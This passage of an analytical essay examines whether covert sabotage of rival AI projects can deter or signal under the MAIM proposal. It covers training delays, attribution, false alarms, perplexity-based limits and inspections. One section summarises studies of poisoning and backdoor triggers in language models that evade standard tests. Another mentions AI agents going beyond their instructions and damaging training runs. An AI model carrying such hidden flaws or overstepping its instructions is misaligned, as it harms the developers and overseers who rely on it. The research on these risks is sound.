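The total delay depends heavily on how quickly the defender learns. If the first attack delays the project by 20 days and each later one causes half the delay of the one before, the total stays below 40 days however many attacks there are. If each causes 90% of the delay of the one before, the limit is 200 days, but the attacker needs 22 successful attacks to reach six months. With one attack per training run, that would take more than six years.

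Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that a racing state would have to divert resources into security, which would slow its project even if no attack came. If the project slowed by 10%, it would lose about 36 days a year, more than it lost to the single attack in the example. Some of the spending would be worthwhile anyway, because it would also protect the models from thieves. Better security would also make later attacks less likely to work, so the attacker would gain some delay now but be less able to cause more later.

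### Planting a flaw

An attacker might also make its rival doubt a model that appears to work. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden malicious behavior into American models, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use its own AI for sensitive military purposes, which would make it harder to turn a technical lead into dominance.

Research on corrupted training data makes this worry more credible. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained language models of several sizes on data containing a small number of corrupted documents. The models learned to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. Roughly the same number of corrupted documents was enough for larger and smaller models, even though the larger ones were trained on far more clean data.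 The largest model was still much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the result may not hold for those.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced a tiny fraction of a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to give harmful answers but did as well as uncorrupted models on standard medical tests, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

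Returning to a saved copy may not solve this problem. If the flaw came from the training data, training the earlier copy on the same data could reintroduce it. The developer would have to find the bad data first, and might not know that there was any.

Neither study shows that a small amount of bad data can stop an AI project. In both, the attack succeeded because the models otherwise worked normally. A developer would finish such a model on schedule and could use it for research, including research on its successor. A planted flaw might therefore help a state that fears domination by the rival, if the flaw keeps the rival from trusting its AI with weapons. It could make matters worse for a state that fears loss of control of AI, because the rival would still be building a very capable system, now with a defect its developers did not know about.

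Claiming to have planted a flaw is easier than planting one, but the targeted government would have good reason to suspect a bluff. It would probably test the model more thoroughly and then have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept, which might be quite a lot during a race.

### Where the computing power is

Delaney thinks computing power is centralized enough to be relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. He notes that a state could defend against this by moving its data centers underground or distributing a training run across several sites. Either would take time and money, which might let the other side catch up.

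Concentration affects the two countries unequally because American developers have far more computing power than Chinese ones. Suppose the largest Chinese data center had 7% of the computing power of the largest American one.

The American site would be the more obvious target, since an attacker could disrupt a great deal of work in one place, but its capacity would also help its owner recover. If both sites used their chips equally well, computing that took 20 days at the American site would take about 286 days at the Chinese one. A developer with less computing power would therefore need longer to repeat the same lost work, unless it could borrow capacity elsewhere. This is a problem for *mutual* deterrence, because the country that is ahead, and that its rivals most want to slow down, may also recover fastest.

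### AI as attacker and defender

AI is also changing how easily attackers can break into a developer's network. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defense research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. Models have improved a great deal since. Attackers can use this ability to find flaws to exploit, and developers can use it to fix them first.

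Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that cyber offense is harder, and defense more feasible, than people generally assume, because such weapons are complex to build. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant as well as its software, and a small mistake could have made the pressure attack fail or given it away. AI could reduce the expert labor that such preparation requires, which would help states that lack large teams of specialists.

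In the case that matters most to MAIM, however, the defender probably has the better AI. The target is the project closest to superintelligence, and its developer can defend its systems with new models before anyone else has access to those models. If they find and fix flaws faster than the attacker's models can exploit them, covert cyberattacks will become less effective as the project gets closer to superintelligence and rivals have more reason to attempt them.

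The developer's advantage has limits. Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until somebody installs the fix, and a company whose AI writes software quickly may also introduce new flaws quickly. Better software does little to stop a trusted employee whom a foreign government has bribed or blackmailed. If AI makes networks harder to break into, states that want to sabotage a project covertly may rely more on insiders and suppliers, including chip factories.

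## Whether hidden sabotage can warn a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to maim to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads a maiming attack and escalates needlessly. Yet they also value cyberattacks that are easier to hide because training is unpredictable. Hendrycks and Khoja's later reply to critics has a similar tension. It argues that MAIM does not depend on attribution, but also that early escalations can "act as a message" when all other communication has failed.

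These aims are compatible up to a point. Some drivers slow down because they know that police use unmarked cars, even though they cannot identify them. Similarly, a state could advertise its readiness to sabotage dangerous projects while hiding each operation. But drivers believe in unmarked cars because the police stop people and tell them why. If every act of sabotage passed for a technical fault, rivals would have only the saboteur's word that it was ready to act.

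### A general expectation of sabotage

A state may hold back because it expects somebody to sabotage a dangerous project, or because it knows that a particular rival has just attacked it and wants it to stop. The second reason requires much more of the victim, which has to recognize the attack, identify the rival and understand what the rival wants.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the general expectation of sabotage can work without attribution. Suppose a state has four rivals, each with an independent 20% chance of wrecking its project. The chance that at least one succeeds is 59%, and the state can calculate this without knowing which rival it would be.

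The risk still has to depend on what the state does. If it faced the same 59% risk whether it began an intelligence recursion or kept human researchers in charge, it would have no reason to avoid the recursion, though it would have a good reason to improve its security. If keeping humans in charge cut the risk to 10%, it would have a reason to choose that safer method. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, trace this requirement to the strategist Thomas Schelling. The target of coercion has to know which behavior is bringing on the harm, and that the harm will end if the behavior does.

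Rivals can connect the sabotage to the behavior they object to by openly declaring their objection, even if they leave the exact line vague. A target might also learn the connection from experience. Vićić and colleagues describe a model by Joseph (2025) in which several possible attackers never identify themselves, but the target notices that attacks keep following the same behavior and eventually changes that behavior. They compare this to Pavlov's dog.

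Such learning would suit MAIM poorly. Pavlov's dog needed many repetitions, whereas a developer might attempt only one recursion. The target also has to recognize the attacks as attacks, because it can't learn to expect sabotage if it mistakes them for hardware failures.

Unless it leaks, a well-hidden attack adds almost nothing to the general expectation that states will sabotage dangerous projects. Stuxnet showed other governments what this kind of sabotage could do, but only after its discovery in 2010. Official statements, exposed operations and the obvious vulnerability of large data centers can all support that expectation.

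### What a specific warning requires

For an attack to work as a warning, the victim has to notice the damage, conclude that it was deliberate, work out who did it, and understand what the attacker wants. If the victim had a 70% chance of getting each step right, it would get all four right only 24% of the time.

At Natanz, the Iranians noticed the damage but did not recognize it as sabotage. Vićić and colleagues report that officials shut down large blocks of machines and fired scientists. According to a participant in the operation, the attackers wanted the Iranians to "feel they were stupid". This may have disrupted the program, but Iran learned nothing from it about American or Israeli demands.

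Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025), in *Sand in the gears*, observe that sabotage usually begins with an intrusion the victim misses and ends with effects the victim can see. Victims often remain unsure what went wrong, and they may also see more planning than there was. During the American War of Independence, a petty criminal sabotaged British naval shipyards, and panicked officers became convinced they faced a much larger and better-directed gang. After a train derailment in India killed 151 people in 2016, the prime minister spoke of a conspiracy directed by Pakistan, but forensic reports ruled out explosives.

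Identifying the attacker helps the victim work out what is being demanded. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, point out that a government would infer different demands from the same unclaimed attack depending on whether it suspected Russia or Iran. An American government might interpret a ruined training run as a demand to stop a recursion if it blamed China, or as punishment for supporting Ukraine if it blamed Russia.

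Ransomware is one exception. Criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them. Unlike corrupted model weights, a ransomware attack comes with a demand, so the victim rarely needs to know who the criminals are.

Vićić and colleagues summarize Borghard and Lonergan (2017) as concluding that coercion is less likely to succeed in cyberspace because cyberattacks often lack the features that Schelling thought necessary. Vićić and colleagues also argue that a victim cannot treat an attack it never detects as a message, so the attacker needs sanctions or diplomacy to convey the demand.

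### Inferring sabotage from a setback

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 training runs, a rival sabotages 50. A serious setback follows in 80% of the sabotaged runs, but also in 20% of the others, because training often goes wrong by itself. That makes 40 setbacks in sabotaged runs and 190 in the others. A developer that knows these figures and has just suffered a setback should put the chance of sabotage at 40 in 230, or about 17%.

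At 17%, a sensible developer would investigate, fix what it could and carry on. Its government would be unlikely to reconsider its AI strategy.

Now suppose the saboteur leaves a distinctive signature, such as a kind of damage that ordinary faults rarely cause. It appears in only 2% of the undisturbed runs, or 19 of them. The chance that a run with this signature was sabotaged rises to 40 in 59, or about 68%. The attack is now a much better warning, but it is no longer well hidden, and the signature may help investigators learn how the attacker got in.

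The developer's conclusion also depends on what it believed beforehand and how often the problem recurs:

| What the developer sees | Chance of sabotage beforehand | Chance of sabotage afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary-looking setback | 5% | 17% |
| Two ordinary-looking setbacks in a row | 5% | 46% |
| Three ordinary-looking setbacks in a row | 5% | 77% |
| One setback with a clear signature | 5% | 68% |
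| One ordinary-looking setback | 50% | 80% |

The rows for repeated setbacks assume that the same saboteur attacks every run or none, and that ordinary faults occur independently in each run. A bug in the developer's own software could also spoil three runs in a row, so the real figures would be lower. Even so, a campaign of hidden attacks may gradually become a warning, whether or not the attacker wants it to.

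In the last row, it is common knowledge that rivals are ready to sabotage a recursion, so a developer that started one might expect an attack half the time. It would then suspect sabotage after almost any setback, which would remove much of the cover that unpredictable training provides. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that common knowledge will stop states from misreading attacks, but it would also lead to false accusations, since one in five of the setbacks the developer suspected would still be an accident.

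This also weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that early escalations can deliver a message after other communication has failed. A developer whose government has heard no threats has little reason to expect sabotage, so its situation is close to the one in the first row of the table. A developer is most likely to understand a hidden attack if it has already received a clear warning by other means.

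Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival that ignores intermediate escalations and demands for transparency gives other states "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. That would be reasonable if the rival could see the escalations. If they were hidden, the rival may have thought it was only fixing a bad training run, and the saboteur would mistake a routine repair for defiance.

### Criminals, AI agents and the identity of the sender

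A developer that finds clear evidence of tampering still has to decide who was responsible. In 2026, rival governments are not the only suspects. Criminals might have broken in to extort money, or an AI agent working on the developer's own systems might have gone beyond its instructions and damaged a training run.

Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make attribution harder for other reasons too. Advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns. An autonomous swarm of AI systems might have no clear operator to punish. Delaney also suggests that China could covertly hire American criminals to damage data centers. Investigators might then identify the culprits but still not know which government, if any, had paid them.

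In the earlier example, suppose the rival still sabotages 50 of the 1,000 runs, and criminals or errant AI agents damage another 50. If that damage also produces the signature 80% of the time, it adds 40 suspicious setbacks to the rival's 40, and the remaining 900 runs contribute 18. The chance that the rival was responsible for a suspicious setback falls from 68% to 40 in 98, or about 41%. The developer can be fairly confident that something interfered with its run, but it can no longer conclude that the rival was probably responsible.

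Pischedda and colleagues argue that victims often do better than this. Few actors have both the motive and the ability to carry out a major attack, so the list of suspects tends to be short. It may well be short for an attack that requires detailed knowledge of a leading AI project.

They also find that anger makes people surer of who attacked them. In their experiment, respondents read about a major terrorist attack on either their own country or another one. All of them read that intelligence agencies and the media thought a particular foreign armed group was probably responsible, although it had not claimed the attack. Those who read about an attack on their own country were substantially more likely to blame the group with confidence, and anger explained part of the difference.

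A saboteur might welcome this tendency, since the victim can get the message without being able to prove who sent it. But anger makes people readier to blame, not necessarily more accurate. Pischedda and colleagues warn that an angry government may be too quick to rule out an accident, and that retaliating against the wrong party could start an unintended escalation. Their respondents also knew that an attack had taken place, whereas an AI developer with a disappointing model would first have to establish that it had been attacked.

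Most specific warnings fail if the target does not know who sabotaged it. A state might halt a training run to satisfy an unknown saboteur, if it somehow knew that was the demand, but it could not open its data centers to inspectors from an unknown country. It also could not be confident that satisfying one unknown attacker would stop the others.

### When the rival blames itself

Hidden sabotage might influence a rival without warning it. A rival whose project keeps failing for no apparent reason may conclude that its approach does not work and give up.

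Vićić and colleagues model this idea formally. One state wants another to abandon a project and threatens sanctions if it continues. The target does not know its real chance of success and has to judge it from the project's results. A secret attack can mislead the target by making those results look worse, but it does no physical damage.

Suppose the sanctions would do the target harm equal to 30% of the value of success. If secret attacks were impossible, it would give up whenever its chance of success was below 30%. Now suppose a secret attack halves its apparent chance, so that a target with a real chance of 50% estimates its chance at 25%. If it suspected nothing, it would give up.

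A target that suspects an attack corrects for it. If *s* is its estimate of the chance that it is under attack, it multiplies its apparent chance of success by 1 + *s*. The point at which it gives up then moves as follows:

| Target's estimate that it is under attack (*s*) | If attacked, it gives up when its real chance is below | If not attacked, it gives up when its real chance is below |
|---|---|---|
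| 10% | 55% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 32% | 16% |

The attack works best on a target that hardly suspects it. When the target's suspicion is 90%, attacking raises the threshold only from 30% to 32%. If the attacker stops, the threshold falls to 16%, because the target blames its poor results on someone else. The attacker may have to keep attacking for almost no benefit, just to avoid encouraging the target.

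Vićić and colleagues conclude that states have good reason to keep such abilities secret, and that a state without them should be wary of pretending to have them. Under MAIM, it would instead be common knowledge that every major power is ready to commit sabotage. This would move rivals toward the bottom row of the table, where hidden attacks create the least self-doubt.

The model leaves out two things. Its target does not become more suspicious after poor results, as the developer in the earlier example does. If it did, the deception would probably wear off sooner. The model also leaves out that real sabotage can destroy work. A state that expects its rivals to keep wrecking its training runs has a lower real chance of success, so this expectation can still deter it.

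The stakes of superintelligence are a more serious obstacle, because a government that expects to gain a great deal from it will tolerate many bad results before quitting. If a state would lose to sanctions only 1% of what it expects to gain from succeeding, an attack that halved its apparent chance of success would make it quit only if its real chance were below 2%, even if it did not suspect sabotage.

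### The cost of proving a capability

A state that wants others to believe it can sabotage AI projects has to give them some evidence, but that evidence may help them prevent the sabotage. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film *Dr. Strangelove* to illustrate the opposite mistake of revealing too little. In the film, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy all life after a nuclear attack. The machine would work perfectly, but it deters nobody because the Soviet Union has not yet told anyone about it.

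Some real weapons, unlike the machine in the film, work only while they are secret. A state that has one can keep quiet and deter nobody, announce it and risk not being believed, or demonstrate it and let the enemy develop a defense. Green and Long cite the American navy, which was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. After a spy ring revealed this to the Soviet Union, the United States lost some of that ability and took years to recover it.

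Many forms of AI sabotage would have the same weakness. Once a developer learns that an attacker used a particular software flaw or employee, it can fix the flaw or remove the employee's access. War on the Rocks' *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* similarly argues that a state that signals a coming cyberattack may lose the access it needs to carry it out.

Revealing a capability sometimes makes sense. *Conceal or Reveal?*, a later article by Green and Long, argues that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could replace it and when the rival may struggle to counter it. In 1983, for example, the United States made public its intercepts of Soviet air defense communications after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. Green and Long suggest that this was an acceptable risk because the intercepts were hardly unique and the Soviet Union would have found it expensive to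 change its procedures.

By this test, secret access to a training run is a poor thing to reveal, because it may have taken years to obtain and the developer may be able to close it off in days. Threatening a data center's supply of cooling, electricity or scarce chips is much safer, because everyone already knows the data center depends on them and the owner cannot easily remove that dependence. But such an attack would usually be overt. Covert sabotage relies on secrecy more than any other rung of the ladder, so it is the hardest to use as a threat.

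A state can sometimes reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet Union learn that the technology was real while feeding it false details. A saboteur might likewise let a rival discover that tampering had caused a training run to fail, without revealing the method. The rival would then search its systems, and the saboteur would have to hope that it looked in the wrong place. The Soviet Union had no obvious place to start looking for how stealth worked, but an AI developer can examine its own logs, code and staff.

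### Private signals between governments

The best argument for covert signaling is the evidence that governments can understand each other's secret operations. Carson and Yarhi-Milo's *Covert Communication* argues that leaders use covert action to convey their intentions to adversaries as well as to hide the action from other audiences. Their cases include the Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan during the Cold War (O'Rourke 2017, *Article Review 76*). Carson and Yarhi-Milo describe a political "backstage" where governments understand what their rivals are doing and the public does not.

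According to *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019), American intelligence agencies concluded in 1951 and 1952, during the Korean War, that United Nations forces and the Soviet Union were fighting a "de facto air war" over North Korea. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved. The American government concealed what it knew, which helped both superpowers avoid public pressure to widen the conflict.

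This secrecy makes it easier for a leader to back down. Troitskiy (2026), in *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas*, says that deniable attacks such as Russia's sabotage of Baltic undersea cables let the target give in through "inconspicuous compliance". A government that changes its policy without admitting it was pressured has less to fear from domestic critics who would call it weak.

Covert sabotage of AI projects makes it unusually easy for the targeted government to back down without admitting it. Projects run late and models disappoint for many reasons, so the government could have a training run canceled and let the developer announce a technical delay. The unpredictability that hides the sabotage would also hide the concession, even from the saboteur, unless the saboteur had good intelligence.

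In other respects AI sabotage is a poor fit. American officials could tell that Soviet pilots were fighting in Korea because the two sides met in combat every day. But engineers at a private company would be the first to see a corrupted training run, and they might blame a bug and never tell the government. Delaney notes that independent companies make many of the key decisions about American AI. A warning meant for the White House would therefore depend on a company reporting the sabotage, and the company could also end any quiet understanding between the governments by going public.

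The signal also has to be credible. According to O'Rourke's account, Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that rivals should take covert action seriously because it uses up resources, risks escalation, and can expose a leader to trouble at home. O'Rourke objects that an open intervention would usually involve more of all three. A rival might therefore see covert action as a sign of weakness. She counts 66 covert and 6 overt American attempts at regime change during the Cold War. In most cases, the government stayed covert because the stakes were too low to justify an invasion.

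Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that when a leader has no realistic overt option, observers compare covert action with diplomacy or with doing nothing, and so see it as fairly resolute. The leaders of two nuclear powers may be in this position. If American officials thought China could not realistically launch a missile strike on an American data center, they might take Chinese sabotage as a sign of real determination.

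But MAIM depends on the threat of a missile strike remaining believable, because the early steps are supposed to show a willingness to escalate. The assumption that makes sabotage look resolute makes that threat less believable. O'Rourke raises the underlying problem when she asks whether a covert intervention can show that a state would also act openly. She suggests that it often shows only that the state was willing to intervene covertly.

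Rovner and colleagues doubt that deniable sabotage can coerce much by itself. Operations small enough to deny tend to be too small to change a determined government's policy, which they suggest is why sabotage has failed to reduce Western support for Ukraine. They think sabotage can do more when it supports sanctions, diplomacy or military action. But they allow that a saboteur may want its victim to recognize the sabotage, since the victim might then lose some confidence in its technological advantage.

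Private signaling can also encourage further attacks. Austin Carson told E-International Relations that when rivals keep each other's secrets, intervening becomes less risky and therefore more tempting. Troitskiy warns that Western governments may make attacks seem normal if they recognize a pattern but play it down in public. A government that kept quiet about a ruined training run and did not retaliate might encourage another attack.

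### Sending a message with the attack

A saboteur could spare its rival much of the guesswork by privately telling the rival's government that it caused the failure, what it objects to, and what would make it stop. In the earlier example, this could raise the rival's belief in sabotage from 17% to near certainty.

The message would need proof, because a state whose spies had heard about a failed training run could claim credit for an accident. The sender could include details that only the attacker would know. These would convince the victim, but its investigators would also learn from them what to look for. The sender should use a method it is willing to lose and keep others in reserve, though a thorough search might find those too.

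A private message also gives the victim evidence it could publish, though other governments might not believe it, particularly if the sender denied everything. Pischedda and colleagues write that the United States suspected al Qaeda of bombing the destroyer USS *Cole* in 2000, but two presidents declined to retaliate because they could not be certain the group was responsible. A signed and detailed admission would make it harder to justify not retaliating.

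Ransomware shows that anonymous demands can work, and an anonymous message would be safer for the sender. It might be enough for a simple demand, such as stopping a recursion. But the victim could not ask what would count as compliance, negotiate a matching limit on the sender's own AI, or hold the sender to its promises. The sender would have to identify itself for both sides to agree to slow down.

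If governments can already exchange private messages, they could use them to warn a rival before anyone attacks. The argument for adding sabotage is that the rival may not believe a message alone. Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action, so American officials might dismiss another one as a bluff. A small attack followed by an explanation would be harder to dismiss.

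The victim would then know who had attacked it and why. The attack would be secret only from the public and other governments, and that secrecy lets both sides back down quietly. Such an exchange would not include damage that the victim mistakes for its own error.

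## Knowing when to act and whether the sabotage worked

Before a state covertly sabotages a rival's AI project, it has to find out whether the project has crossed the red line, and afterwards whether the project has stopped. The rival will try to hide both. Satellites can photograph a new data center, but they cannot show whether humans or AIs are doing the research inside, or whether last month's training run failed.

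### What an outsider can see

Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers essay on observability describes four difficulties in watching a rival's progress. One is that states tend to track computing power, chips and data centers because these can be counted. Better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much, but they don't show up in satellite images.

Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with far less money and infrastructure than American companies used for their leading models, and attributed much of this to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them. But R1 only brought a Chinese company close to the American frontier. It is good evidence that governments can misjudge the gap between rivals, but weaker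 evidence that anyone could build superintelligence without large data centers.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend computing power as a measure of ability, citing a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. But a correlation across models of very different sizes may not help an analyst compare two models near the frontier. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that some kinds of training turn computing power into ability more efficiently than others, so total computing power can be misleading.

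AI may also progress too fast for rivals to respond in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* defines breakout time as the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond permitted capabilities, and argues that rivals have to detect and respond to a violation within that time. If, for example, a rival's spies need 60 days to notice a recursion and 30 to check their evidence, its leaders need 30 to decide, and the sabotage needs 20 to take effect, the whole response takes 140 days. That is fast enough if the recursion takes six months to produce superintelligence, but too slow if it takes three. Arnold worries about a takeoff lasting only days, which would be too fast for any government process of this kind. Hendrycks, in a post that MIRI quotes, expects a recursion to take months and to be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage".

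A third difficulty is that the work is dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. China would have to watch many places, though lax security makes them easier to penetrate. Outsiders can study the many models that Chinese companies publish, but Arnold thinks foreign spies would find the companies themselves much harder to penetrate. The two governments might therefore differ greatly in how well they can observe each other, which is awkward for a system that depends on mutual observation. The proposal suggests AI-assisted inspections in case AI development becomes less centralized. Arnold objects that the tools for such inspections do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

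Finally, spying can itself provoke a rival. A spy who learns how close a project is to a recursion probably also learns something about how to build one, so the target cannot easily tell monitoring from theft. It may respond with more secrecy, or spread false information to make its AI look less advanced. As Hendrycks and Khoja reply, poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence. But a policy of sabotaging projects that cross a line depends more than most policies on knowing which projects have crossed it.

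### Gradual progress toward the line

David Abecassis points out in the MIRI essay that a state can approach a red line by "salami slicing", or taking steps too small to justify a response. The share of AI research done by AI is growing in much this way, and better spying would not solve the problem.

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has published several measures of this growth. In one measure, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, as Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and humans still supervised the work.

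Other measures rose more slowly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on difficult decisions about what to do next in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. A rival whose threshold for acting was AI-led work would see a project approaching it quickly, while one that tracked the speed of research might be less alarmed.

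A rival also could not work out from the 26% figure how much time it had. The share would reach 100% in early 2028 if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or before the end of 2026 if it kept multiplying at the same rate. Neither is a good forecast, because the last few tasks may be much harder to hand over than the first, but an analyst with only the two published points could not rule out either. Anthropic chose to publish those points, and a more secretive developer might publish nothing.

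The proposal defines a recursion as fully autonomous research, and Anthropic's supervised work does not meet that definition. But supervision comes in degrees. If AIs chose, ran and interpreted every experiment, and a human approved a summary each week, the developer could still say that a person was in charge. An outsider would struggle to tell a careful supervisor from one who approved everything.

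Abecassis adds that AI abilities tend to improve together. A company that trains a model to write better software will probably also make it better at AI research, so its rivals may have no separate, plainly dangerous project to object to. The developer can then improve the finished model with further training and software tools, in ways it did not fully foresee when testing it.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a strong case for acting in the extreme scenario, where a huge fleet of AIs is designing the next generation without human involvement. They write that disruption "would clearly be warranted" at that point. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as a rival could react. An earlier threshold would leave more time, but the activity that crossed it would look more like ordinary software development.

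### Limits based on perplexity

In late 2026, leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested a more exact way to draw limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text. Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

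To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model some text and records the probability *p* that the model assigned to each next word (in practice, often part of a word). The average of −ln *p* is the model's loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to that power, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

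*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the scale OpenAI published and that the company's latest models score below 0.8. These scores are presumably losses rather than perplexities, since perplexity cannot be lower than 1.

A numerical limit on perplexity seems harder to salami-slice than a phrase like "fully autonomous", but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers could easily game it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any word containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, though it might still be an excellent scientist. An auditor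 would spot this trick, but might miss a subtler one or disagree with the developer about whether it was a trick.

A developer could also respect the limit on perplexity and still make its AI much more capable. Perplexity measures only the results of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that, at a fixed perplexity, models anyone can download have improved about 52% as fast as the best such models have overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' private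 models, which Ivanov does not assume, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

Larsen and colleagues think further training may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They also warn that a company held at the limit could keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If it later broke the agreement, it could catch up very quickly, and its rivals would have less time to respond than before the limit existed. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as an incomplete standard that a competent third party could enforce and improve.

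The harder problem for MAIM is that an outsider cannot measure a model's perplexity, and a precise red line is useful only if someone can tell whether a project has crossed it. A foreign government would need access to the pretrained model, which the developer might never release. Altman and Brockman addressed their proposal to AI companies, and according to Constantin it does not specify an initial limit, who would check compliance, or a penalty.

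### Mostly false alarms

Even fairly accurate intelligence can produce mostly false alarms when rival projects rarely cross the line. Suppose a government's analysts make 100 assessments of rival projects, and in two of them the project has crossed the line. The analysts detect 90% of real crossings and raise a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. On average, the government receives about 12 alarms, of which 1.8 are correct and 9.8 are false.

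It could demand more evidence before acting:

| Rule for acting | Average number of alarms | Share that are real | Share of real crossings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assessment is enough | 11.6 | 16% | 10% |
| Two independent assessments must agree | 2.6 | 62% | 19% |
| Three independent assessments must agree | 1.6 | 94% | 27% |

Each extra check removes most of the remaining false alarms but increases the number of real crossings missed. The reduction in false alarms depends on the assessments being independent, which they often will not be. If China were buying chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, as in Arnold's example of a false alarm, the same purchases might mislead all three teams of analysts.

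A false alarm does less harm when a government starts with covert sabotage, since damaging a harmless training run is much less serious than bombing a harmless data center. But the lower stakes may tempt a government to act on weak evidence. If the government in the example sabotaged a project after every alarm, about ten of its twelve attacks would hit projects that had not crossed the line.

Those attacks would also weaken deterrence. A developer that avoids a recursion still faces a 10% chance of a false alarm at each assessment. If analysts assess it ten times a year and their errors are independent, it has a 65% chance of being attacked at least once that year. It would have less reason to avoid a recursion if doing so offered so little protection.

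### Threats, inspections and the circularity charge

Inspections could clear up many of these false alarms, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can use the threat of maiming to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular. To make a credible threat, a state must be able to tell when its rival has crossed the line. If it needs inspections to tell, it cannot use the threat to get them.

Abecassis sees one solution, threatening things the attacker can already identify, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. He considers this unprecedented and close to blackmail, and he thinks any transparency a state gained this way would need very careful checking. Such threats would also skip most of the proposal's escalation ladder, which reserves attacks on unrelated targets for the top rung.

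Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat does not need a precise line. They cite the vague American threat of nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack, as well as law, where words such as "reasonable" govern behavior without an exact definition. They add that tax law, which mostly avoids such words, is particularly fragile. A precise rule encourages people to go right up to its limit, while a vague one may keep them further back. This is a good argument for ambiguity when a project advances in small steps.

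But both comparisons involve observable acts. If a cyberattack blacked out half of the United States, the government would know about the blackout, and only its response would be uncertain. Courts decide what was reasonable after hearing evidence that both sides have to disclose. With AI, the line may be vague and the act may also be hidden, and ambiguity helps only with the vague line.

Hendrycks and Khoja also answer that transparency can grow step by step. States start with spying, rough warnings and continuing talks, then agree to limited checks, which let them set more precise limits and ask for better checks. The process can begin without inspections, since a state can already see some of its rival's data centers and steal some of its secrets. So the argument is not strictly circular, but it requires the early, poorly informed threats to work well enough to start the process.

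Suppose the government in the false-alarm example responds to each of its 11.6 alarms by demanding an inspection instead of ordering sabotage. Suppose also that 90% of the rivals that have crossed the line refuse, as do 30% of those that have not, to protect commercial or military secrets. The government would then receive about 4.6 refusals, of which 1.6 would come from real violators. A refusal raises the chance that a rival has crossed the line from 16% to about 36%, so a government that sabotaged everyone who refused would still be wrong most of the time.

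If inspections become routine and only 5% of innocent rivals refuse them, the chance that a refusal comes from a violator rises to 77%. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that transparency can build on itself. It also shows why the period before inspections are routine is dangerous. A state then has the least basis for its threats, even though it needs them most to get the first inspectors in.

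### What inspectors could check

Published proposals are more convincing about locating chips than about learning what the chips are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a chip could determine its location to within tens to hundreds of kilometers by measuring how long signals take to reach it from several known points. In most cases, that is close enough to identify the country. Cameras that reveal tampering could confirm that declared chips stay where they are, and satellite images could help find undeclared data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose these measures mainly to stop smuggling, and they acknowledge that chip-based controls would not be perfectly secure.

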